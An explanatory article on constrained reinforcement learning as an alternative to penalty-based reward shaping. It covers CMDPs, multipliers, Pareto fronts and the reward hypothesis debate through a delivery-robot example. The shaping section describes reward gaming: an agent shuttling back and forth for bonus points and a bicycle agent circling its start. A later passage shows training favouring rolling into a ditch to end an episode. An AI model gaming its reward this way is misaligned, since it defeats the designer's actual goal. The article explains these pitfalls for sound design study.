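# Constrained multi-objective reinforcement learning as an alternative to reward shaping for rules and safety requirements

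## Rewards, penalties and limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error. The software acts and receives a numerical score, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. When the behaviour must also respect a rule, such as a speed limit or a ban on certain answers, designers usually subtract points from the score for each breach. Constrained multi-objective reinforcement learning instead measures breaches separately, limits them, and searches for the best performance within that limit. The mathematics comes from engineering control problems, such as holding down delays while raising throughput. Researchers now apply it to robots, video-game characters and language models.

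### A delivery robot and its score

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a campus from a depot to a door. A lawn lies between them, and a paved path goes around it. The robot must be quick and stay off the grass.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary for newcomers. The robot's control software is the agent, and the campus is its environment. Each second, the agent reads the current state (the robot's position and heading) and picks an action, such as steering left. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. In this example, the robot earns 100 points for reaching the door and loses 1 point for every second on the way. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities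 of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything from the past that matters for the future.

A single reward says little about whether an action was wise. Turning onto the path costs seconds now and may pay off only much later. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the total of the rewards over an episode (here, one trip), often with later rewards counted for less:

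$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, the 100 points for delivery are worth about 67 if the door is 40 seconds away and about 49 if it is 70 seconds away. For simplicity, the arithmetic below uses $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting.

Trips vary, because wheels slip and pedestrians get in the way, so what training tries to raise is the expected return, the average over many trips under the same policy. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that works for any quantity $f$ measured along the way, and not only for the reward:

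$$J_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over trips made under $\pi$. Replacing $f$ with the reward $R$ gives the expected return $J_R$, and replacing it with "seconds on the grass" gives the average time the robot spends there.

### Shaping that speeds learning

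The robot's reward does not yet include a term for grass, so the best policy is to drive straight across the lawn. The obvious remedy is to add one. Researchers call this reward shaping, but they use the phrase for two practices with quite different purposes.

Reward shaping can give the agent hints. A robot that scores 100 only at the door may wander for a long time before it first gets there, so a designer might give it 3 extra points for every second in which it moves closer. If the robot also loses 1 point per second for time, it gains 2 points for each second of forward motion and loses 1 for each second of backward motion. It can then gain a point every two seconds by moving back and forth, for as long as the trip lasts, and has no reason to deliver anything. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a real case from 1998, in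 which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but did not punish it for heading away, and the agent circled its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper on which those slides are based, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and supplied a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then the discounted difference:

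$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the robot, let the potential be minus 3 points for every metre still to go, at a speed of one metre per second. A step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3, so shuttling gains nothing. Over a whole trip, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

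If the potential at the door is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies with and without the bonus are the same. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. The 1999 abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states the converse, that any other kind of added term may produce a worse policy unless one assumes more about the problem.

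Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but the gain depends on the task. Ng and colleagues tested it on small grids where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Using a rough estimate of the steps left to the goal as the potential substantially reduced learning time. On a humanoid robot, a far larger problem, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary shaping terms.

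Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which policy is optimal, but for the same reason it can't enforce a rule. Suppose the designer gives every patch of grass a potential of minus 10 and everything else zero. The robot loses 10 points when it rolls onto the lawn and gets them back when it rolls off, so the straight route across the grass is as attractive as before.

### Shaping that changes the best policy

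Keeping the robot off the lawn takes a term that does alter the ranking. The usual choice is a penalty. The designer defines one or more costs $C_k$, each a signal that measures how far the agent is breaking rule $k$, gives each a fixed weight $w_k$, and subtracts:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_k w_k\, C_k(s,a)$$

Roy and colleagues gave an agent in a game-like navigation task a reward with separate penalties for looking away from a marker, entering lava and running out of energy. Constrained methods are an alternative to this kind of penalty shaping, where the penalties represent requirements rather than hints. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the example of an agent that must avoid obstacles on its way to a target. Avoiding them helps the agent arrive, but it is also a requirement in its own right, which the agent should not be free to trade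 away.

The delivery robot needs only one cost, which is 1 for each second on the grass and 0 otherwise. The table shows four policies it might learn, with the expected return and cost of each, and the total after subtracting a penalty at three different weights.

| Policy | Trip time | Expected return | Expected cost (seconds on grass) | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=1$ | Total at $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
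| Straight across the lawn | 40 s | 60 | 30 | **45** | 30 | 0 |
| Path, cutting one bend | 55 s | 45 | 10 | 40 | **35** | 25 |
| Path, with a late short cut | 65 s | 35 | 15 | 27.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Path all the way | 70 s | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | **30** |

The best policy depends on the weight. Below 0.75 the robot does best to drive straight across, between 0.75 and 1.5 to cut the bend, and above 1.5 to keep to the path. The weight sets how much a second on the grass counts relative to a second of delay, and at $w = 1$ they count equally. The robot ignores the rule if the weight is too low, but if it is too high and some contact with grass is unavoidable, the robot may do best not to set out at all.

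### Limits in place of weights

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and state how much of the cost is acceptable. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and the standard reference for it is a book. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several objectives, which minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold the others down. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the problem is

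$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $d_k$ is the limit on cost $k$. The definition has lasted well: *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it, with a single cost, and cites Altman. Some authors write a constraint as a second reward that must reach a minimum, which suits a requirement such as "deliver at least 95% of parcels". Reversing the sign turns one version into the other.

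Under both approaches, the designer needs a way to measure each breach. A penalty also needs a weight, in points per second on grass, while a CMDP needs a limit, in seconds on grass. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, that this difference in units matters a good deal. A limit describes the outcome the designer wants, and anyone can check afterwards whether the model met it. A weight has no meaning on its own, because it only sets the importance of one quantity relative to others that may have different units. A groundskeeper could probably say that six seconds on grass per trip is tolerable, but would struggle to say how many delivery points a second on grass is worth. Some limits are still hard to choose, and Roy and colleagues concede that intuition alone is often a poor guide.

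A policy that keeps every cost within its limit is feasible, and the solution to a CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. With a limit of 6 seconds, only the last policy in the table is feasible, and its return is 30. If the limits are so strict that no policy meets them all, the problem has no solution. For a single cost, a simple check is to find the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve, ignoring the task, and compare it with the limit.

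The robot can do better than 30 by randomising. Suppose it follows the path to the bend and cuts the corner there with probability 0.6. Its expected cost is then 0.6 × 10 = 6 seconds, exactly the limit, and its expected return is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 30 = 39. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest expected return, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomise. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with $M$ constraints and at least one feasible policy has an optimal randomised policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one constraint and needs one extra action, at the bend.

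Because the limit applies to the average, the robot still spends 10 seconds on the grass on six trips in ten. The best policy also depends on where trips begin, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with a two-state example. If a quarter of the robot's trips started on the far side of the lawn, with no grass in the way, it could cut the bend on 80% of the others and still average 6 seconds. People may also object to a machine that chooses at random. The same essay mentions accountability and explainability as reasons why engineers often prefer deterministic policies, for instance in autonomous driving. But the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one, and finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means there is no known efficient method that works in every case.

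One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In the table, cutting the bend dominates the late short cut because it is faster and touches less grass, so a designer would have no reason to pick the late short cut at any weight or under any limit. None of the other three policies dominates another, because each gains speed only by spending more time on the lawn. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. It contains the outcomes of those three policies and of the randomised one, which has a return of 39 and a cost of 6. A designer can use either a weight or a limit to choose a point on this front, but the two methods do not always reach the same points, because some requirements cannot be expressed with any fixed weights.

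The habit of putting everything into one score rests on the reward hypothesis, an idea associated with Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward. CMDPs are in tension with this hypothesis. Roy and colleagues do not try to refute it, but they point out that even if a suitable reward function exists for every task, it may be too complex for a person to write down. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and do not want a constraint for everything.

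Advocates of constrained training say that when a rule is not negotiable, the designer should specify how much violation is tolerable and let training find the penalty weight, because a weight fixed in advance only sets how much task reward offsets a given violation. Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed weights in deep learning generally, and Roy and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, constraints can also save designers much of the work of engineering rewards.

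## Requirements that no fixed weights can express

With a limit of 6 seconds on the grass, the delivery robot does best to cut the bend on 60% of trips. No penalty weight produces the same behaviour. Above 1.5 points per second the robot always keeps to the path, and just below 1.5 it always cuts the bend. At exactly 1.5, both routes and every mixture of them total 30, so the robot has no reason to cut the bend on 60% of trips rather than 10% or 90%. The main theoretical argument for limits over fixed weights starts from cases like this one, and it is easiest to see in a problem with a single decision.

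### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent can take a risky action, which earns 1 point and has a cost of 1, or a safe action, which earns 0.4 and costs nothing. The designer allows an expected cost of at most 0.2. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected return and expected cost are

$$J_R = p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.6p, \qquad J_C = p$$

The limit rules out any $p$ above 0.2. The return grows with $p$, so the best feasible policy takes the risk 20% of the time and earns 0.52. Never taking the risk also meets the limit, but earns only 0.4.

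With a fixed weight $w$ in place of the limit, training maximises

$$J_R - w\,J_C = 0.4 + (0.6 - w)\,p$$

For any weight below 0.6, this total rises with $p$, so the agent always takes the risk and its cost is 1, five times the limit. For any weight above 0.6, the total falls with $p$, so the agent never takes the risk. At exactly 0.6, the total doesn't depend on $p$ and every policy scores 0.4. The policy the designer wants is then optimal, but so is taking the risk every time.

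More careful tuning would not help, even if the designer would accept any cost between 0.1 and 0.3, because the cost jumps from 1 to 0 as the weight passes 0.6. A cleverer reward would not help either. Any fixed reward gives each of the two actions one average score, so the expected total is linear in $p$ and, unless it is constant, is highest at one end of the range of $p$.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

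The number 0.6 is still special. The usual way to solve a CMDP attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to each limit. This is a weight that training raises while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers while the agent stays within it. The total to maximise, called the Lagrangian, charges the agent for cost above the limit and credits it for cost below:

$$L(p,\lambda) = 0.4 + 0.6p - \lambda\,(p - 0.2)$$

At $p = 0.2$ the last term is zero and $L$ is 0.52 for every multiplier, so the maximum of $L$ over $p$ is always at least 0.52. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the maximum is exactly 0.52, the return of the best feasible policy, so 0.6 is the correct multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a general theorem that in a CMDP, the maximum of $L$ at the correct multipliers always equals the best return that the limits allow. The theorem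 does not guarantee that an ordinary learning algorithm will find the best feasible policy when given a reward with these multipliers fixed.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls this the "scalarization fallacy". Scalarization means combining several rewards into one number. The argument against the fallacy has three premises.

*Expected returns are linear in how often the agent does each thing.* The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

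$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the entries add up to 1. Multiplying each entry by the matching reward or cost, and adding up, gives the expected return apart from the same factor:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_f(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \nu_\pi(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

If the delivery robot doubles the share of its time spent on grass, its grass cost doubles. If it follows one policy on some trips and another on the rest, its return and cost are the averages of the two policies' returns and costs, weighted by the share of trips on which it follows each.

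*A fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.* An agent cannot choose its occupancy measure freely, because it must reach a state before it can act there. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes the achievable measures as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, though possibly elsewhere too, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

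*Some CMDPs have only randomised optimal policies.* In the two-action problem, for example, the only deterministic policies are to always take the safe action, which earns too little reward to be optimal, and to always take the risky action, which breaks the limit.

Fixing the weights of such a CMDP at any values, even the correct multipliers, produces an ordinary MDP with a single reward. Some deterministic policy is optimal for that reward, but no deterministic policy is optimal for the CMDP. Training on the fixed reward can therefore converge to a policy that is not optimal for the CMDP. If a policy that is optimal for the CMDP also maximizes the fixed reward, then by linearity so does every mixture of the two, and the fixed reward has infinitely many optimal policies.

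Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always picks each move with probability one third, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. But playing all three moves at random with equal probability is the only strategy that can't be exploited, because an opponent who can adapt will soon beat a player who always plays rock. In a CMDP, the multipliers act as the opponent. If an agent in the two-action problem always took the risk, a multiplier that was still being updated would rise above 0.6 and the agent's score would drop. Freezing the multiplier removes this pressure. Updating it throughout training restores the pressure, but often makes the policy swing back and forth.

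### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example of a more complete failure. An agent has to monitor two regions, with a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions at the next step, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The one-third requirements are minimums, but they play the same role as limits on a cost.

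The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so in the long run the agent spends a third of its time in each of the three places. No feasible policy allows more time at the base, because the two regions already take up two-thirds of the agent's time.

A weighted sum gives the agent 1 point for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in region 2. The table covers the possible weights.

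| Weights | Behaviour with the highest score | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to the base at every other step, as often as the rules allow | Half the time is left for two regions that need two-thirds |
| One above 1, and larger than the other | Stays in that region for good | The other region gets no visits |
| One exactly 1, the other below 1 | Divides its time in any way between the base and one region | The other region gets no visits |
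| Equal, and both above 1 | Stays away from the base once it has left | The base gets no lasting share, and the best policy gives it a third |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | All policies tie |

The right policy scores highest only in the last row, where it ties with every other policy, including one that never visits region 2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, the policies that solve a CMDP are always among those that score highest under the correct multipliers, but other policies may score just as high. When a single policy has the highest score, a designer can safely fix the multipliers and recover it. In the monitoring problem, where all policies tie, choosing the right one is exactly as hard as the original task.

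The problem remains even when the requirements do not fill all of the agent's time. If each region needed only a quarter of the time, the best policy would return to the base at every other step and divide the remaining steps evenly. Equal weights below 1 bring the agent back to the base as often as possible, but they do not determine how it divides the remaining steps. If the weights differ even slightly, the agent abandons the region with the lower weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say the problem is not contrived, which seems right for any task in which an agent must share its time or resources in given proportions.

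### The shape of the front

Plotting each policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis, shows why weights fail in this way. If the agent may randomise, the achievable points form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The Pareto front is the upper left edge of this set. For the delivery robot, it consists of two line segments joining the path (cost 0, return 30), the cut bend (10, 45) and the lawn (30, 60). Their slopes, 1.5 and 0.75 points per second, are the weights at which the robot changes its behaviour.

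Choosing a weight is like lowering a ruler onto the set from above, with the weight setting the ruler's slope. The ruler stops at a corner unless its slope matches an edge, in which case it lies along the whole edge and every point there ties. So when an agent may randomise, every point on the front is optimal for some weight, but the points between corners are optimal only in a tie. A limit is a vertical line that can cross the front anywhere. For example, a limit of 6 seconds crosses it partway along the first edge.

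If the designer forbids randomised policies, only separate points remain, without the edges between them. Suppose the agent in the two-action problem also has a cautious action with reward 0.5 and cost 0.2. None of the three deterministic policies dominates another, and the cautious one is best under a cost limit of 0.2. Its score under a weight $w$ is $0.5 - 0.2w$. This beats the safe action's 0.4 only if $w$ is below 0.5, and it beats the risky action's $1 - w$ only if $w$ is above 0.625. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the cautious action never ranks first, even in a tie.

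The cautious action lies below the straight line from safe to risky, so the Pareto front is concave there. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) state in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours solutions in a concave part of the front. These parts can be long, and as a designer gradually varies the weight, the agent will jump from one end to the other. An agent that may randomise can do without the cautious action, because mixing safe and risky actions in a ratio of four to one earns 0.52 at the same cost of 0.2.

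Dents can also appear when randomness is allowed. Most current agents are neural networks, and a single network may be unable to represent the required mixture of policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging two policies differs from averaging the parameters of the networks that implement them. If one network steers left around a tree and another steers right, a network with parameters halfway between them might drive into the tree. The designer could keep both networks and pick one at random before each trip. This is manageable for two networks, but the averages produced by constrained training can involve a long sequence of networks, and storing them all is impractical.

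### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These results bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward can express any goal. In 2021, *Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, went further and proposed that reward maximisation could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues wrote a direct reply, which quotes the paper's claim that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Silver and his co-authors regarded maximising one cumulative reward as the general problem, and multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

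Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is a special case of several rewards, so a method for several also handles one, but not the other way round. Weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front. A single number also cannot express a strict order of priority, in which the smallest gain in safety outranks any gain in speed. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when the priorities change, because it has information that an agent trained only on the total lacks. They accept that one reward is sufficient for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others.

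*Reward is enough* is about what could give rise to intelligence, which is to some extent a separate question from whether fixed weights can express a designer's requirements. An agent might become very capable by maximising a reward that expresses those requirements badly. Vamplew and colleagues make the related argument that, even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make this a poor way to build it.

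*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. For each definition, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward is one that depends only on the current step and not on earlier history. In a simplified version of one counterexample, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a switch A and a switch B. The agent may press either switch in the first room, as long as it presses the other one in the second. The long-run scores of the two acceptable policies (A then B, and B then A) add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each total contains the reward for every switch in every room exactly once. So no Markov reward can place both acceptable policies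 above both unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment if one exists, and correctly report when none does. However, their acceptable policies are all deterministic, so the results do not directly cover CMDPs with randomised solutions. Using several rewards widens what a designer can express. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards can characterise it. In the two-room example, two limits are enough, one requiring the agent to press A at least half of the time and the other at most half of the time.

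In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identify five conditions that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, some of them uncertain. Four of the conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, under which preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number. The fifth ensures that this number breaks down into rewards for single steps, and it generalises conditions from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). Preferences correspond to some reward if and only if they satisfy all five conditions.

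Goals with limits can violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that a coin toss has already decided the lottery but nobody has seen the result. If the result is C, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the choice is between A and B, as before.

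In the two-action problem, let policy A take the risk 20% of the time and policy B always take it. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the agent follows A or B one time in five and plays safe otherwise. The mixture with B takes the risk 20% of the time and earns 0.52, while the mixture with A takes it 4% of the time and earns 0.424. Both meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the mixture with B, which earns more. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of preference reversal in a small environment with four possible histories.

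They conclude that CMDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal, but this could equally mean that the notion is too narrow. A limit on expected cost works like a shared budget, in which the risk an agent may take in one situation depends on how much it takes in others. This dependence violates the independence axiom, but it is not obviously irrational. A city that caps the yearly number of accidents across a fleet of vehicles has a preference of this sort. The axiom is more persuasive for a one-off decision, where an average over many cases means less.

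Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies as the designer does, not only to put the right policy first. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to favour the better policies among the rest. Under this definition, they prove that an objective built from several rewards reduces to a single reward only if it is a weighted sum of them. A goal with a limit therefore does not reduce to a single reward, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit. In the two-action problem, for example, the policies get better in the designer's eyes as $p$ grows from 0 to 0.2 and worse after that, while the expected value of a fixed reward can only rise all the way, fall all the way or stay flat.

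Skalse and Abate also concede that the difficulty nearly disappears under a weaker definition. If the task is simply to follow one particular deterministic policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal. In the three-action problem, a bonus for the cautious action would be enough. But the designer would have to know that the cautious action was the answer before writing the reward. A limit is useful because the designer can set it without knowing this.

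Zahavy and colleagues offer a way around this problem. They study goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, a class that includes CMDPs. They prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies, giving the same reason as Szepesvári, and then show that a reward which changes during training is enough. Their method is a game between two players. One sets the reward in each round, in response to what the agent has done so far, and the other is an ordinary learning algorithm that tries to maximise it. With suitable algorithms for both players, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the best solution. The remaining error after $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

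In the two-action problem, the weight would hover around 0.6. The agent would always take the risk in some rounds, eventually about one in five, and never take it in the others. No single round's policy would solve the problem, but their average would. So an algorithm that only maximises rewards can solve a constrained problem, as long as something else keeps changing the reward. This supports a good deal of what the defenders of single rewards say about algorithms. It gives less support to the hypothesis about goals, because the limit defines the task, rather than any of the temporary rewards.

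### Do designers want randomised policies?

Fixed weights cannot single out a randomised policy, but this may matter little if designers would reject such a policy anyway. The objections about accountability and explainability still stand even if engineers use pseudorandom numbers, which they can replay to reproduce a result. Szepesvári also doubts that any user would be happy with a solution that picks at random from several policies.

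The policy needs little randomness. Each limit requires at most one extra action, so a robot with one limit and ten thousand states needs to toss a coin in only one state. But replacing that coin toss with a fixed choice lowers the best feasible return by nearly a quarter in both examples, from 0.52 to 0.4 in the two-action problem and from 39 to 30 for the delivery robot.

Fixed weights do even worse if the designer allows only deterministic policies. The choice is then between separate points, and the front they form can have dents. When randomisation is allowed, the right policy at least ties for best at some weight, but among deterministic policies the right one may be the cautious action, which no weight selects.

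The monitoring problem also shows that fixed weights can fail to express a requirement even when it doesn't call for randomness. The designer wants the agent to divide its time in certain proportions. An agent that remembers its last few moves can do this on a fixed schedule: base, two steps in region 1, base, two steps in region 2, and so on. This schedule gives each place exactly a third of the time and is easy to predict, explain and audit. But a weighted sum can't single it out, just as it can't single out the coin-tossing policy. At weights of 1 and 1 the schedule ties with everything else, and at any other weights another policy scores higher. The coin is needed only when the agent has no memory. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues in effect supply that memory by letting the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts.

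The objection is stronger when the agent can choose from a fine range of actions. Suppose a vehicle picks a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns $\sqrt{v}$ and incurs a cost of $v$. Each increase in speed brings a smaller gain than the last, so the front curves outwards with no flat edges or dents. A weight $w$ of at least 0.5 then gives a single best speed, $v = 1/(4w^2)$. If the cost limit is 0.2, the right weight is about 1.12, and the vehicle meets the limit exactly without randomising. A weight of 1.15 would give a cost of 0.19, so a small error in the weight has little effect. A fixed weight can therefore express the requirement in a problem like this, though the designer still has to find the right one.

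## Tuning penalties, and the cases where a penalty is enough

The vehicle's designer could calculate the right weight, about 1.12, with a formula. Most tasks have no such formula, so designers pick a weight, train an agent, look at its behaviour and try again. The work grows quickly with the number of rules, because each rule adds a weight and the weights interact. For an absolute ban, though, a designer can sometimes use any large enough weight without tuning it precisely.

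### Searches with one, two and three rules

Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to find good penalty weights as rules are added. Their agent had to cross an arena to a goal, earning 1 point on arrival and small bonuses for getting closer. The rules required it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and have energy left 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination of weights, they trained one agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

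| Rules | Training runs | Runs that kept the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many, at weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching a goal, and all seven agents followed the rule that required it. Lava interferes much more. Only two pairs of weights, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, worked with both rules.

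Each added rule multiplies the number of runs by seven, while the share of good ones shrinks. But the 343 failures do not rule out suitable weights. Seven values spread over a hundredfold range differ from their neighbours by a factor of more than two on average, so a good combination could easily lie between them. With only one run per combination, some weights may also have failed by chance. Few designers would search this way, because someone who sees an agent walking through lava will raise the lava weight rather than work through the rest of the grid. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge and other search strategies would reduce the burden.

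The task itself also caused some of the difficulty. Roy and colleagues trained another agent with five rules as constraints and adjusted the multipliers during training. The agent followed the rules but failed the navigation task entirely, even after 10 million steps. It succeeded only after they added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

### Why weights are hard to set

The delivery robot stops cutting the bend at a penalty weight of 1.5 because the shortcut saves 15 seconds and puts the robot on the grass for 10 seconds. If the designer doubles all the rewards, the threshold doubles to 3. If the bend is wider and the shortcut saves 20 seconds with the same time on the grass, the threshold is 2. The right weight therefore depends on both the scale of the reward and how the environment works.

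A penalty weight that suits one environment may be far too high for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from a record of their earlier episodes. It tested eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in five simulated environments to find the largest that kept the average return above 75% of the return without a penalty. The largest was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. In DarkRoom, a weight of 3 reduced the return by at least a quarter.

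The best penalty weight may also change during training. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes how an agent that must reach a target without hitting obstacles can become reckless if the collision penalty is low and reluctant to explore if it is high. An untrained agent crashes often, so if the penalty for each crash is very large, it may learn to stay still before it has ever reached the target. The same penalty might do no harm to an agent that already knows how to steer.

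A weight that changes during training can avoid this conflict. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) trained a controller to follow power demand while keeping inlet and outlet temperatures within limits. Early in training, the controller followed demand closely and broke the limits. As the penalty weights grew, it learned to stay within the limits and follow demand where it could. It broke the limits less often, and by smaller amounts, than controllers trained with fixed weights.

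Penalties on every step may also encourage an agent to end the episode as soon as possible, and bonuses may encourage it to delay the end, as Roy and colleagues point out. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for every second in which its camera is not on the path, and a trip also ends if the robot rolls into a ditch. Early in training, before the robot has learned to aim the camera, a full trip along the path scores 100 − 70 − 70 = −40, while rolling into a ditch after 5 seconds scores −5 − 5 = −10, so training favours the ditch. If the designer instead gives 2 points for every second of correct aim, a robot that has learned to aim gains a net point for every second it delays its arrival. Roy and colleagues prefer costs of 1 or 0, partly because a designer can require the opposite behaviour by swapping the two values, without turning a penalty into a bonus.

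According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, a 2025 paper on legged robots, most work on constrained learning still uses fixed weights, which researchers tune beforehand by hand or by automated search.

### When a large enough penalty works

The best case for a fixed penalty is an absolute ban that some policy can obey with certainty. The limit on the cost is then zero. Let $J_R^0$ be the highest expected return of any policy that never breaks the rule. Such a policy pays no penalty, so its total is $J_R^0$ at every weight. A policy $\pi$ that sometimes breaks the rule has a lower total if

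$$J_R(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi) < J_R^0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad w > \frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R^0}{J_C(\pi)}$$

The fraction is the extra reward that $\pi$ gains by breaking the rule, divided by the cost it incurs. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of the rule-breaking ones has the largest ratio:

$$w^* = \max_{\pi\ \text{deterministic},\ J_C(\pi) > 0} \frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R^0}{J_C(\pi)}$$

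At any positive weight above $w^*$, every deterministic policy that breaks the rule scores less than the best policy that follows it. So does every randomised policy that breaks the rule, because its return and cost are averages of those of deterministic policies. The agent therefore follows the rule and gets the highest return the rule allows. Raising the weight further changes nothing, because policies that follow the rule never incur the penalty.

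For the delivery robot with a total ban on grass, the ratios are (60 − 30)/30 = 1 for driving straight across, (45 − 30)/10 = 1.5 for cutting the bend and (35 − 30)/15 ≈ 0.33 for the late short cut. The robot keeps to the path when the penalty weight is above 1.5, the largest of these ratios.

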